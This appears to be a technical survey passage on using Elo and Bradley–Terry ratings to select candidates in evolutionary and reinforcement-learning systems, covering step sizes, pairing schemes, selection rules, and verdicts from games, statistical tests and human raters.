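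A candidate that keeps learning needs a K that stays above zero, because its old results describe a weaker version of it. As *A Discrete Evolutionary Model for Chess Players' Ratings* (2011) puts it for chess, a high K gives more weight to recent results. If an agent gains g points of strength per match, its rating lags behind by about 4sg/K points. Adding the square of this lag to the variance sK/2 gives the mean squared error, which is smallest when

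K = 4 (s g²)^(1/3)

The best K is about 22 for an agent that improves by one point per match, and about 1 for an agent that improves by a hundredth of a point per match. It depends on the improvement per match, not per hour of training, which may be why a K as small as 0.1 could work for the simulated football agents even though their strength kept changing during training.

### Newcomers, stale ratings and uncertainty

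A new candidate needs a starting rating, and this affects selection. If newcomers start at the pool's average and the optimiser keeps the highest-rated candidates, an untested candidate outranks roughly half of those that have played. If they start far below the average, they may be discarded before they have played enough matches to raise their rating.

The starting rating can affect a candidate's fitness value for a long time. In the system by Liu, Wang and colleagues, a child enters at 1600 and gets 12 verdicts with a K of at most 32. After those 12 updates, about 57% of any initial error remains, compared with about 31% in their variant with K = 64.

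One remedy is to give newcomers placement matches, ideally against anchors, before they can be selected or discarded. Another is to use a larger K at first, as chess rating systems do for inexperienced players. A child could also start at its parent's rating, which is sensible if edits are small, but it would then inherit any inflation from the parent's lucky results. Nair and colleagues instead reserve a quota of places for newcomers.

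Their reasons are that newcomers need many matches to get an accurate rating and that veterans' ratings become "sticky" as old matches dilute recent ones. The second reason applies to a batch fit or a shrinking K. Their own update uses a constant K, so old matches lose influence at a steady rate, and a veteran's rating changes as fast as a newcomer's if both play equally often. A rating does become stale when a candidate stops playing, so a candidate that got lucky early can keep its high rating indefinitely, even after the rest of the pool has changed.

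Glicko and TrueSkill handle newcomers and inactivity by storing an uncertainty with each rating. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes both. Glicko gives each rating a deviation, updates it in batches of matches called rating periods, and can raise it between periods, up to a maximum. TrueSkill represents each competitor's skill by a mean and a standard deviation, and a drift parameter increases the standard deviation between rounds.

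The uncertainty in effect chooses K separately for each candidate. If a rating has variance v before a match against an equal opponent of known strength, its variance afterwards is

v′ = 1 / (1/v + 1/(4s²))

and the corresponding step size is v′/s. With a standard deviation of 350 points, K is about 350 and a win adds 175 points. With a standard deviation of 50, K is about 14 and a win adds 7. An optimiser can also use the uncertainty for selection, for example by keeping candidates that are reliably good while giving more matches to those that might be.

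### Pairing schemes

A match gives the most information about ratings when the players are equally strong, because that information is proportional to E(1 − E), where E is a player's expected score. A match across a 400-point gap provides a third as much information as one between equals, and a match across an 800-point gap provides about a twenty-fifth. Pairing candidates with similar ratings is therefore more informative. A Swiss tournament does this by matching candidates with similar records in each round.

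At the start of a run the ratings are mostly noise, so pairing by rating is little better than pairing at random. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) simulated different splits of the available comparisons between random and Swiss rounds. An even split, with the random rounds first, gave the best results on average.

The schemes also differ greatly in how many pairings they need, which the table gives for pools of 8 and 100 candidates. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a travel-planning agent by ranking eight of its responses to the same request. The last column, taken from that paper, shows how often the trained agent's plans beat reference plans.

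| Scheme | 8 candidates | 100 candidates | Win rate in *ArenaRL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, one round | 4 | 50 | – |
| Each child against its parent | 8 | 100 | – |
| Simple knockout | 7 | 99 | – |
| All against one anchor | 7 | 99 | 27.8% |
| Swiss, about log₂ N rounds | 12 | 350 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 198 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 198 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 4,950 | 32.9% |

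Simple knockouts need few matches but rank all the candidates except the winner poorly. In a random draw of eight, the two best candidates have a 3 in 7 chance of being in the same half, so the second best is often eliminated before the final even if every verdict is right. In the seeded version, every response first plays a reference response, which the model produces by always choosing its most likely next token. The results determine the draw, which keeps the strongest responses apart until the later rounds.

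Before this training, the agent won 16.4% of its comparisons, so every scheme that Zhang and colleagues tested helped. The differences between schemes are less certain, because the test set has 250 requests, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Seeding saves only half of the matches in a group of eight, but the saving grows quickly with group size.

*WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of scheduling matches in a system that evolves reward programs for reinforcement learning. A vision-language model judges video frames of the agents trained on these programs. In king of the hill, the current winner meets each challenger in turn, so ten candidates need 9 matches. A five-round Swiss tournament needs 25, and playing all pairs takes 45. On saved candidates from a late stage of training, the Swiss tournament found the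 same top three as all pairs for $8.48 instead of $15.40. King of the hill cost $2.97, but its choice depended on the order of the challengers.

King of the hill is the cheapest format for a single tournament, but its whole run cost more in model calls than the Swiss run. The system needed six rounds of assessment to reach a policy it accepted, compared with two under Swiss, and the resulting policy was weaker. The Swiss run also did better than the run with all pairs, but Triantafyllidis and colleagues do not conclude that Swiss ranks more accurately, because each run changed and discarded different candidates.

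Two other projects found that Swiss tournaments produce nearly the same rankings as comparing every pair. *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical search, ranked the candidates for each query with 1,500 comparisons instead of 11,175, and about 6% of all pairs came out in a different order. *PsychePass* (2026), which ranks language models as therapists, reports that four Swiss rounds were about twice as efficient as comparing all pairs and gave very similar rankings.

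Matching each child only against its parent is an efficient way to decide whether to keep the child, but it compares distant relatives poorly because the errors add up over generations. With 100 matches per generation, the estimated rating gap between a candidate and its ancestor ten generations back has a standard error of about 110 points. Extra matches against other members of the pool, or against an anchor, shorten the chain of comparisons.

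### When counting wins is enough

If every candidate plays every other candidate equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks them by their number of wins. This follows from the condition found earlier, that each candidate's expected wins under the fit equal its actual wins. If the fit rates A above B, then A has a higher expected score than B against each of the other candidates, and an expected score above 0.5 against B. A's total expected wins are therefore higher than B's, so A won more matches. By the same argument, candidates with equal ratings have equal wins.

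A rating doesn't improve the order in this case, so an optimiser that compares all pairs can use win rates directly, as Zhang and colleagues do. Sequential Elo can even make the order worse, because its ratings depend on when the wins happened.

Ratings become useful when schedules are uneven. If A wins 60% of its matches against opponents rated 1200 and B wins 80% against opponents rated 900, counting wins puts B first. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model gives A about 1270 and B about 1141. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) presents the model as a natural extension of ranking by wins to such schedules.

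Swiss tournaments deliberately match winning candidates with stronger opponents, so some candidates face harder schedules than others. *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (2026) describes the trade-off between points scored and strength of opponents as the main difficulty in ranking the players. *ArenaRL* and *WATERFALL* rank by wins and break ties with the Buchholz score, the sum of the opponents' points. Strength of schedule therefore affects the ranking only among candidates with the same number of wins, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit accounts for it for all candidates.

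### Selection rules

The simplest selection rule keeps the candidates with the highest ratings. It uses only their order, so a one-point difference at the cut-off has the same effect as a 300-point difference. It also favours lucky candidates. If 20 equally strong candidates each play 20 matches, the highest rating will be about 145 points above the average, which implies a 70% chance of beating a typical member of the pool. New matches among the leaders show how much of such a lead is luck. The elite pool in *WATERFALL* also includes candidates that nearly tie with the leaders, which makes the cut-off less strict.

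A threshold rule replaces a candidate only when its rating falls far enough below another's. For the football agents, the threshold was 21 points. A suitable threshold depends on K. With K = 0.1, noise moves a rating by about 3 points, so a 21-point deficit is strong evidence that the candidate is weaker. With K = 32 and independent rating errors, a candidate would be rated at least 21 points below an equally strong one about 39% of the time.

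Sampling by softmax, which Liu, Wang and colleagues use to choose parents, gives every candidate some chance. A candidate with rating R is chosen with probability proportional to

e^(R/T)

where the temperature T sets how strongly the choice favours high ratings. If T = 173.7, a candidate with a 400-point lead is ten times as likely to be chosen, and a rating error of 53 points changes a candidate's relative chance by a factor of only about 1.4. If T = 10, the same error changes it by a factor of about 200, and the rule behaves almost like keeping only the top candidate. The temperature should therefore be large compared with the error in the ratings, or the optimiser will mostly be selecting for noise.

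## Verdicts from games and statistical tests

In a game, the rules decide who wins, and winning is usually the whole aim. So a rating computed from game results is close to the true objective, and an agent can't raise it by flattering a judge. The rating can still mislead, because luck decides some matches and the rating measures strength only against the opponents in the pool.

Selection by Elo rating began with agents that played video games and simulated football. It later spread to a physics problem, where a statistical test replaces the game.

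### The cost of relying on game results

Researchers had tried long before that to evolve chess programs by having them play one another. A chess program looks several moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, whose parameters set the value of each piece, king safety and so on. *Simulating Human Grandmasters* (David, van den Herik and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments from about 2009 that evolved 35 such parameters.

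Using game results as fitness can take a long time. If a population starts with 100 random programs, every pair plays once, and a game takes 10 seconds, one generation needs 4,950 games, or 825 minutes, and 100 generations take about 57 days. Earlier projects had limited the length of games or the size of the population, and their programs remained weak.

A Swiss tournament needs fewer games, about 350 for 100 programs, so 100 generations would take about four days on the same machine. But each program would play only seven games, so its rating would have a standard error of about 130 points.

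David and colleagues instead used no games in the first phase. A program's fitness was the square of the number of positions, out of 5,000, in which it chose the same move as a human grandmaster. Checking a position took less than a millisecond, so 200 generations took about two hours. The best program agreed with the grandmasters on 32.4% of these positions and on 30.7% of 5,000 new ones.

Ten repetitions produced ten programs of similar strength but different styles. In the second phase, these ten evolved for 50 generations by playing one another. Ten programs form only 45 pairs, so the phase took about 20 hours even with four games per pair. The best program then scored 60.9% over 500 games against Crafty, a descendant of the two-time computer world champion Cray Blitz. This corresponds to a lead of 77 Elo points over Crafty. The best imitator had scored 50.9%, a lead of 6 points.

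For this selection, David and colleagues ranked the programs by their results, without using Elo ratings. Results are enough for a ranking when every pair plays equally often.

Random starting points are less of a problem if a program can learn from individual positions as well as from final results. *Temporal-Difference Learning for Dragonchess* (2026) tests this kind of learning on a chess variant with three boards. A program that learned its evaluation function through self-play reached an Elo rating of 1653, and one with an evolved function reached 1678. The two were statistically indistinguishable in direct matches. A program with a handcrafted function reached 1592.

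### Capture the Flag

Selection by game results can also work from a random start if the agents learn from something else between selections. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins.

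An agent takes 4,500 actions in a match, and the result doesn't show which of them helped. Agents that received a reward only for the final result learned nothing. The game also awards points for events such as picking up a flag, but the standard point values aren't necessarily the best for learning. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own table of rewards for 13 kinds of event, and let selection adjust the values.

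Training then has two objectives. Between selections, an agent changes its network weights to maximise the expected value of

Σ γ^t w(ρ_t)

where ρ_t is the game event at time t, w is the agent's own reward table and γ is a discount factor just below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Selection changes w and the hyperparameters to maximise the probability that the agent's team wins. An agent never receives its Elo rating as a reward. The rating only affects which reward tables and networks survive.

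To rate individual agents from team matches, Jaderberg and colleagues assumed that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings, and fitted the ratings to the match results by maximum likelihood. At intervals, the program compared each agent i with another agent j, using the estimated probability that two copies of i would beat two copies of j:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−2(Ri − Rj)/400))

The factor of 2 comes from adding the ratings of two identical players. A 74-point lead therefore implies a 70% chance of winning, instead of the 60% it would imply in a one-on-one match.

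The paper's replacement rule is ambiguous. According to the paper, the losing agent copied the better one if an agent's estimated win probability was "less than 70%". Taken literally, this would trigger replacement even between agents of almost equal strength. More plausibly, the weaker agent was replaced when the stronger one had at least a 70% chance of winning. The weaker agent took over the other's network, reward table and hyperparameters. Each inherited value then had a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down, and the agent played 1,000 games before any further change of this kind.

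Ratings also influenced who played whom. The program favoured agents whose estimated chance of beating a given agent was near 50%, weighting them by a normal curve with a standard deviation of one sixth. An equally strong agent was about twice as likely to join the match as one with a 70% chance of winning or losing, and about five times as likely as one with an 80% chance.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) report in *Capture the Flag* that their agents overtook average human players after about 100,000 training games and strong ones after about 180,000. An agent that trained against itself with the game's standard points levelled off below the strong humans. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of evolving the rewards, because that agent also lacked a population to learn from and had a simpler memory.

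The tests against people matter because a rating from training doesn't measure how agents perform against outsiders. In a tournament with 40 human players, a pair of humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of agents. The agents reacted faster than people, but strong players still won only 21% of games against agents whose observations were delayed by 267 milliseconds.

However, two professional games testers learned to beat a pair of the agents consistently on one fixed map after six hours of practising against them and studying their preferred routes. The testers won only 25% of games when the map changed every game. The agents' high rating within the population had not ruled out a habit that a new opponent could exploit.

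### Simulated football

Liu, Lever and colleagues adapted this method to their two-against-two football agents. Each agent learns from its matches by reinforcement learning and copies a randomly chosen agent if its expected score against that agent is below 0.47. The program picks four of the 32 agents at random for each match, which lasts up to 45 seconds and ends at the first goal. It then updates the Elo ratings with K = 0.1, using the average rating of a team's members as the team's rating.

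An agent first becomes eligible for replacement after learning from 2 billion frames of play, and again after every further 400 million. The program compares it only with agents that have processed at least 400 million frames since their last replacement. After a replacement, each hyperparameter has a 10% chance of mutating, with changes on a scale of 20%.

The waiting periods give a new combination of network and hyperparameters time to show its effect. They also keep copies of one early leader from filling the population.

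The agents learn from four rewards. Two depend on goals, with a reward for scoring and a penalty for conceding. The other two, called shaping rewards, give frequent feedback for running towards the ball and for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. Each reward r_j has its own weight α_j and its own discount factor γ_j, so an agent maximises the expected value of

Σ_j α_j Σ_t γ_j^t r_j,t

The discount factors determine how far ahead an agent plans for each reward. An agent acts every 0.05 seconds, so a reward's value halves with every third of a second of delay at a discount factor of 0.9, and with every three and a half seconds at 0.99.

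An agent's total reward can't show whether its reward weights are good. If the weight on running towards the ball is high, an agent can collect a large total by chasing the ball while its team loses. Totals from two agents with different weights aren't comparable either. Match results provide a common measure, so Liu and colleagues could use Elo ratings to choose which weights and discounts to keep.

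The selected weights changed as the agents improved. The reward for running towards the ball quickly lost importance relative to the others, and its discount factor evolved towards short-term planning. The agents came to plan further ahead for scoring goals and for moving the ball towards the goal. The penalty for conceding a goal fell towards zero at first, then rose again late in training, when the agents began to focus more on defence.

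Some of these trends may be due to chance, since a hyperparameter with little effect on winning can drift or spread along with a good network. To check this, Liu and colleagues repeated one experiment with three random seeds. The learning rate of the critic, the network that predicts future rewards, fell in a similar way each time. The learning rate of the network that chooses actions was less consistent. They concluded that performance depended more on the critic's learning rate than on the other network's.

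The agents learned to work as a team, although none of the rewards were for teamwork. Early in training, both members of a team crowded around the ball. Later they spread out, and passes over more than 10 metres became as common as interceptions over that distance. Liu and colleagues also placed an agent with the ball in front of two opponents, with a teammate to the left or right, and ran 100 trials for each side. After 5 billion training steps, the agent's team completed 0 passes on one side and 31 on the other, with 100 and 90 interceptions. After 80 billion steps, it completed 76 and 56 passes, with 24 and 27 interceptions.

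### A cycle among football teams

Winning depends on the opponent, even when the rules decide every match. Liu and colleagues played a million matches among ten teams from earlier training runs and found three teams that formed a cycle.

| Match | First team wins or draws | Second team wins |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 59.7% | 40.3% |
| B against C | 71.1% | 28.9% |
| C against A | 65.3% | 34.7% |

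The Elo ratings did not reflect this. B came first with 1084 points, C second with 1069 and A fifth with 1016. The usual formula puts B's expected score against A at about 60% (the paper gives 62%), but B won only 40.3% of their matches. A program that discarded low-rated teams would remove A before B, although A is a difficult opponent for B.

The percentages for the first team include draws, so they don't prove the cycle on their own. A beat B more often than it lost only if fewer than 19.4% of their matches were drawn. But Liu and colleagues found the three teams by Nash averaging, a way of weighting opponents. It gives weight to exactly three teams only if they form a cycle or are all evenly matched.

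The choice of opponents also affected the conclusions about training methods. The variant with a separate discount factor for each reward had the highest Elo rating in a tournament among Liu and colleagues' own trained teams. Against the three teams in the cycle, it learned faster than an otherwise identical variant without separate discount factors but ended up weaker.

### Bayes factors in place of games

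Flynn, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Quantum Model Learning Agent*, used Elo ratings to select models of quantum systems. A quantum system's behaviour is determined by its Hamiltonian, a sum of terms that each describe one physical interaction. In their largest experiment, the system had four quantum bits and 18 possible interactions. Each candidate model includes a subset of these interactions, so there are 2^18, or 262,144, candidates.

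Flynn and colleagues fitted each model's parameters using experiments designed for that model, then compared models in pairs on the combined experiments of both. The log-likelihood of a set of measurements under each model would be a natural metric, but someone has to choose the experiments, and that choice can favour some models over others.

The comparison uses a Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly data favour one model over another. If Li and Lj are the log-likelihoods of models i and j on the combined data, the Bayes factor is

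B = e^(Li − Lj)

Model i wins if B is greater than 1. The strength of the evidence also replaces the constant K in the Elo update:

Ri ← Ri + |log₁₀ B| × (S − E)

Suppose two models have ratings of 1000 and 800, and the Bayes factor is 10^100 in favour of the winner, so the step size is 100. The higher-rated model would gain 24 points if it won, and the lower-rated model would gain 76 if it won. If the Bayes factor were only 2, the step size would be 0.3, and the match would barely change the ratings.

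Because this weighting makes decisive matches count for more, a model's rating no longer predicts how often it wins. A model that narrowly beats two equally rated models, with Bayes factors of 10^5, and then loses to a third with a Bayes factor of 10^50 ends up about 20 points lower. Liu, Wang and colleagues use a similar weight in their system for evolving agents, but base it on a language model's confidence in its verdict.

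Ratings are useful here because each pair of models has its own data and the program compares only some of the pairs. With 14 models, for example, it compares each one with five to seven others, which takes about 42 comparisons instead of 91. If all models used the same data, ratings would be unnecessary. The logarithm of the Bayes factor would be the difference between two fixed log-likelihoods, so sorting the models by log-likelihood would give the result of every match.

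### From ratings to parents

Every model starts each generation with the same rating, including the two best from the previous generation, which survive automatically. Otherwise, those two would start with a lead from earlier matches, and new models would struggle to overtake them. But resetting the ratings also discards what those matches showed about the survivors' strength.

After the matches, a model's fitness is its rating minus the lowest rating in its generation. The program discards the weaker models and chooses parents from the rest with probabilities proportional to fitness. In the table's example of six models, the top four can become parents. The F1-score measures how well a model's interactions match the true ones, and a perfect match scores 1. The last two columns show the chances of selection under two other fitness functions.

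| Model | F1-score | Elo rating | Fitness | Chance by Elo | Chance by number of wins | Chance by log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.0 | 909 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| b | 0.2 | 944 | 35 | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| c | 0.4 | 1042 | 133 | 26% | 20% | 25% |
| d | 0.5 | 1007 | 98 | 19% | 13% | 0% |
| e | 0.7 | 1011 | 102 | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| f | 0.8 | 1084 | 175 | 34% | 33% | 26% |

Subtracting the minimum matters because the zero of an Elo scale is arbitrary. If chances were proportional to the raw ratings, model f would have a 26% chance and model d 24%, so the four models would have nearly equal chances. But the subtraction also makes selection depend on the worst model's rating. If model a were rated 809 and the others stayed the same, model f's chance would fall from 34% to 30%.

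In this example, the expected F1-score of a parent is 0.62 with Elo, 0.58 with the number of wins and 0.49 with log-likelihood. Log-likelihood gives a model without a single correct interaction a 23% chance of being chosen as a parent. Flynn and colleagues also list a method that scores higher than Elo, at 0.63, by ranking the models by wins and giving the top four chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The main argument for Elo is that it needs fewer comparisons.

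Flynn and colleagues also tested the fitness functions on a generation of 28 models, repeating each test 25 times. They chose Elo as a good balance between the quality of the next generation and computing time, but they warned that other functions may do better under other conditions.

In 100 runs of the full search, the program found exactly the right set of interactions 72 times. The F1-score was at least 0.88 in every run. Since the true model had nine interactions, this means that no run got more than two of the 18 possible interactions wrong. A typical run trained about 430 models, or 0.16% of all possible models.

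These conditions were favourable because the true system was a simulation and its exact model was among the candidates. The comparator was also very reliable, since the model with the higher F1-score almost always won, usually with a Bayes factor above 10^50. Language-model judges are rarely as accurate on close pairs.

### Recent use with measured results

RoboPhD is the recent system closest to these early ones, because its matches are also based on measured results. In an experiment with agents that translate questions into database queries, Borthwick and colleagues count an answer as correct if the query returns exactly the right set of rows.

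Within one batch of questions, the matches between the three agents can't form a cycle. If A answers more questions correctly than B, and B more than C, then A also beats C. The rating is useful for combining batches, because each iteration draws databases at random and some are harder than others. An agent's raw accuracy depends on which databases it got, but comparing agents on the same questions removes much of that effect.

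Borthwick and colleagues also say that Elo handles cycles naturally, such as when A beats B on one sample of questions, B beats C on another and C beats A on a third. Elo can process these results, but only by reducing them to a single order, as it did with the football teams. A cycle across different samples may also be luck. If one agent is right 75% of the time and another 70%, and their errors are independent, the better agent wins only about 57% of batches of 20 questions and ties another 13%.

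Turning accuracies into wins also discards the margin. An agent gets the same credit for winning by one correct answer as for winning by ten, whereas the Bayes factor gives decisive results more weight. Keeping the margin would probably make the ratings more precise, but a batch of unusually easy or hard questions could then move them further.

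## Verdicts from people

Most people can say which of two cars drives better, even though driving has no rules that decide a winner. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) used these judgements to evolve reward functions, short programs that give an agent points at each step of a simulation. GPT-4 writes these programs, so nobody trains a reward model.

Hazra and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: driving through a neighbourhood, making a humanoid robot run, and opening a door with a robotic hand. They mainly compared it with Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best reward function found so far. Eureka originally needed a fitness formula, and they object that anyone who could write a good one could probably write the reward function too.

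### One generation of REvolve

REvolve runs for seven generations and creates 16 reward functions in each.

1. The program picks one of 13 sub-populations and then one or two parents from it, favouring high ratings in both choices.
2. GPT-4 either changes one component of a single parent or combines components from two parents. Both options are equally likely.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a new agent on each reward function. For the driving task, this takes about 50 hours per generation on 16 GPUs.
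4. Ten people each watch 20 pairs of videos, 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better one or call a tie. They also tick boxes for aspects of the behaviour that were good or need work.
5. Elo with K = 32 turns the choices into ratings, starting from 1500. A new reward function stays only if its rating is at least the average of its sub-population.

The raters' only written feedback is these ticked boxes, which the program turns into sentences for GPT-4. In one example, raters approved of a car's speed and lane keeping but not of its steering. GPT-4 then rewrote the smoothness reward to penalise large steering changes more heavily.

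Agents from different generations also compete, and every rating changes at the end of each generation. If people gave scores instead, they would have to adjust their standards as the agents improved.

With 200 verdicts per generation, each new agent can play at most 25 matches. After 25 matches with K = 32, about 31% of any error in the starting rating remains, so the ratings understate large differences between agents.

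### Results against Eureka

A new group of raters compared the best agent from each method, and the table shows the resulting Elo ratings. Hazra and colleagues gave Eureka the same kind of human ratings and feedback as REvolve. The "Auto" versions of both use a hand-written fitness formula and no human feedback.

| Source of the behaviour | Driving | Humanoid | Robotic hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
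| REvolve | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve Auto | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka Auto | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

REvolve's rating leads over Eureka correspond to expected scores of 61%, 54% and 60%. With K = 32, a rating fluctuates by about 53 points in the long run, so none of these leads is convincing on its own. REvolve led in all three tasks, but Hazra and colleagues ran each method with only two random seeds.

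They also used the best driving rewards to train new agents in two unfamiliar environments. In a new landscape with similar traffic, the REvolve agent drove for an average of 1,146 of 1,500 steps, compared with 759 for Eureka and 710 for the expert-written reward. In heavier traffic, the averages were only 135, 99 and 71 of 1,000 steps.

### Elo fitness and written feedback

The experiments don't show how much of REvolve's success came from the Elo ratings and how much from the raters' comments, because REvolve Auto replaces the ratings with a formula and also removes the comments. Separating the two effects would require one run with ratings but no comments, and another with comments but the formula as the fitness function. The comparison between REvolve and Eureka tests the search method, since both use ratings and comments.

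One result suggests that the comments mattered. On the hand-written driving formula, the best reward function from REvolve scored 0.84 and the best from REvolve Auto scored 0.81. REvolve Auto selected candidates by this formula, so selecting by human ratings should not have led to a higher score. The comments are a more likely explanation, although a gap of 0.03 could be chance.

The ratings may also have had little influence on which reward functions became parents. If the chance of being chosen is proportional to the rating, a reward function rated 1600 is only 14% more likely to become a parent than one rated 1400. Most of the selection would then come from the rule for keeping new reward functions.

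*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes a related system that doesn't use ratings. A language model writes six reward functions per round, and a person picks the best and worst of the resulting videos. The model then writes six more, using both choices as examples. Five rounds take 49 comparisons if each round counts as nine (five to find the best of six videos and four to find the worst of the rest) and choosing the overall winner counts as four.

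Yu and colleagues used this method to teach a humanoid to jump like a person. In the first round, the volunteer chose a robot that tried to use both legs but never took off over one that left the ground by lifting one leg. A formula based on height would have ranked them the other way round. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred the final jump to one from a language model that had received no feedback.

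### Rating whole trajectories

REvolve's ratings affect which reward functions survive, but the agents never receive them as rewards. Ju, Hei and colleagues (2024), in *ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards*, use ratings to train the agent directly. Their method rates trajectories, the sequences of states and actions in individual episodes. It takes trajectories from the agent's memory, compares them in pairs and calculates the usual Elo change, K(S − E). It then divides this change equally among the k steps of a trajectory, so that each step receives

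K(S − E) / k

If K = 16 and a trajectory of 2,000 steps beats an equally rated one, it gains 8 points, split equally among its steps at 0.004 each. Ju and colleagues justify the equal split by assuming that the errors in the steps' values are independent and follow the same logistic distribution. The equal split also gives credit to bad moves in a winning episode, so the agent needs many comparisons to tell them apart from good ones.

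A critic network stores these values. If G_t is its estimate of the long-term value at step t, the trajectory's rating is

Σ_t (G_t − γ G_{t+1})

where γ is the discount factor. The derivation treats the next step's value as fixed, but the algorithm raises the values of all the steps together, and most of the increase cancels out. With γ = 0.99 and 2,000 steps, the rating rises by only about 1% of the intended amount. The change is still in the right direction, so the effect is like using a much smaller K.

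The usual approach trains a reward model on the preferences, scoring a trajectory by the sum of its steps' rewards, and then trains the agent to maximise those rewards. Ju and colleagues skip the separate reward model and pass the surprise term S − E directly to the critic. Their method is still closer to a reward model than to a table of ratings, because the critic is also a network with shared weights and can rate trajectories that nobody has compared.

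The experiments by Ju and colleagues provide little evidence about human raters. They call the verdicts expert preferences, but fixed rules based on game scores and episode lengths produced them. In Pong, for example, the game with the better score margin ranks higher. If the margins are equal, two winning games tie, and otherwise the longer game ranks higher. The method did better than the alternatives they tested on four Atari games, but people would give less consistent verdicts than these rules.

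### The cost in human judgements

In this example, a run lasts 10 generations, each with 20 new candidates. Comparing every pair takes 190 verdicts per generation, while a five-round Swiss tournament takes 50. The table allows 90 seconds per verdict, enough to watch two videos like REvolve's and decide. It uses a wage of $12 an hour, the rate reported for raters in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025).

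| | All pairs | Swiss, five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts for the whole run | 1,900 | 500 |
| Rater time | 47.5 hours | 12.5 hours |
| Wages | $570 | $150 |
| Standard error of each rating | 80 points | 155 points |
| Verdicts with three raters per pair | 5,700 | 1,500 |
| Standard error with three raters | 46 points | 90 points |

The standard errors use the earlier approximation for equal opponents, and the last row also assumes that the raters' errors are independent.

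If a reward model takes D human verdicts to train and a rating takes v per candidate, the reward model needs fewer verdicts once there are more than D/v candidates. Here v is 9.5 when all pairs are compared and 2.5 with the Swiss tournament. Yu and colleagues cite more than 10,000 comparisons for learning to press a button. If D is 10,000, the reward model needs fewer verdicts after about 1,050 candidates (about five runs) with all pairs, or 4,000 (about 20 runs) with the Swiss tournament.

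Harder tasks need more data. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) trained its reward model on 182,000 annotated pairs of videos. A reward model trained on that many pairs would need fewer human comparisons than Elo ratings only after about 19,000 candidates with all pairs, or 73,000 with the Swiss tournament. A search over a few hundred reward functions has far fewer candidates than that, but training a language model can have enough, because each sampled response counts as a candidate.

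These estimates assume that the reward model stays accurate. The video project collected new data partly because existing datasets came from older video generators and no longer matched what people wanted from current ones. If a reward model trained on 10,000 verdicts needs 20% new data for every run, each run takes 2,000 new verdicts. That is more than comparing all pairs takes, so the reward model would never save verdicts, however many runs it was used for.

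Yu and colleagues also compared their method with reward models, using a formula to simulate a person's preferences. With 49 comparisons, their method beat reward models trained on 15,000 comparisons in seven of nine tasks and tied in the other two. But the language model also beat the reward models in those seven tasks without any feedback. Much of the result therefore comes from the language model's prior knowledge, and it doesn't show that 49 comparisons can generally replace 15,000.

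### Fatigue and delay

Besides wages, human verdicts require people to be available after every generation. The volunteers in Yu and colleagues' trials waited several hours between rounds. REvolve's 1,400 verdicts would take about 35 hours at 90 seconds each, compared with about 350 hours for training the driving agents, but *R^2E* (2026), which describes a later system for evolving reward functions, still calls REvolve's human feedback costly.

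Human raters also get tired. In *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) asked nine students to evolve virtual soft robots that moved "adorably", "weirdly" or "solemnly". Each student made 30 choices in each of 20 generations, or 600 in total. The winner of each comparison became a parent without being given a rating. The students generally found the task interesting, but most felt burdened by it, and their concentration tended to fall.

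Miyazaki and colleagues mainly used a vision-language model as the comparator, and compared its first-generation choices with the students'. The model and the students agreed on 43% of pairs for "adorably", 62% for "weirdly" and 56% for "solemnly". With 90 pairs per word, only the result for "weirdly" is clearly different from chance. Even so, selection by the model and selection by the students both produced robots with wide, spreading movements for "weirdly" and nearly square bodies for "solemnly".

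*EvoMaestro* (2026) lets experts inspect an evolving population of programs, give instructions in ordinary language, combine promising ideas and remove unproductive ones. One such instruction can convey more information than a win-or-loss verdict.

### Disagreement among raters

People often disagree about the same pair. In the 10,461 comparisons between language models that *Whose Gold?* (2026) analysed, the two experts who judged a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. A majority vote can't settle these ties without an arbitrary rule.

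When several people judge the same pair, each vote can count as a separate Elo match, so the votes don't have to be combined into a majority verdict. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) tests this approach with simulated raters and favours it over majority voting. But in Elo, disagreement implies that two candidates are close in quality. If 60% of raters strongly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, the ratings differ by about 70 points, just as they would if every rater slightly preferred A and chose it 60% of the time.

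With more than two candidates, pooling can reverse the majority's choice. Suppose 60% of raters rank three candidates A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But if every rater judges every pair, B wins 70% of its matches and A only 60%, because everyone prefers B to C. A Bradley–Terry fit therefore puts B about 53 points above A, implying that B would beat A 58% of the time, although only 40% of raters prefer B to A.

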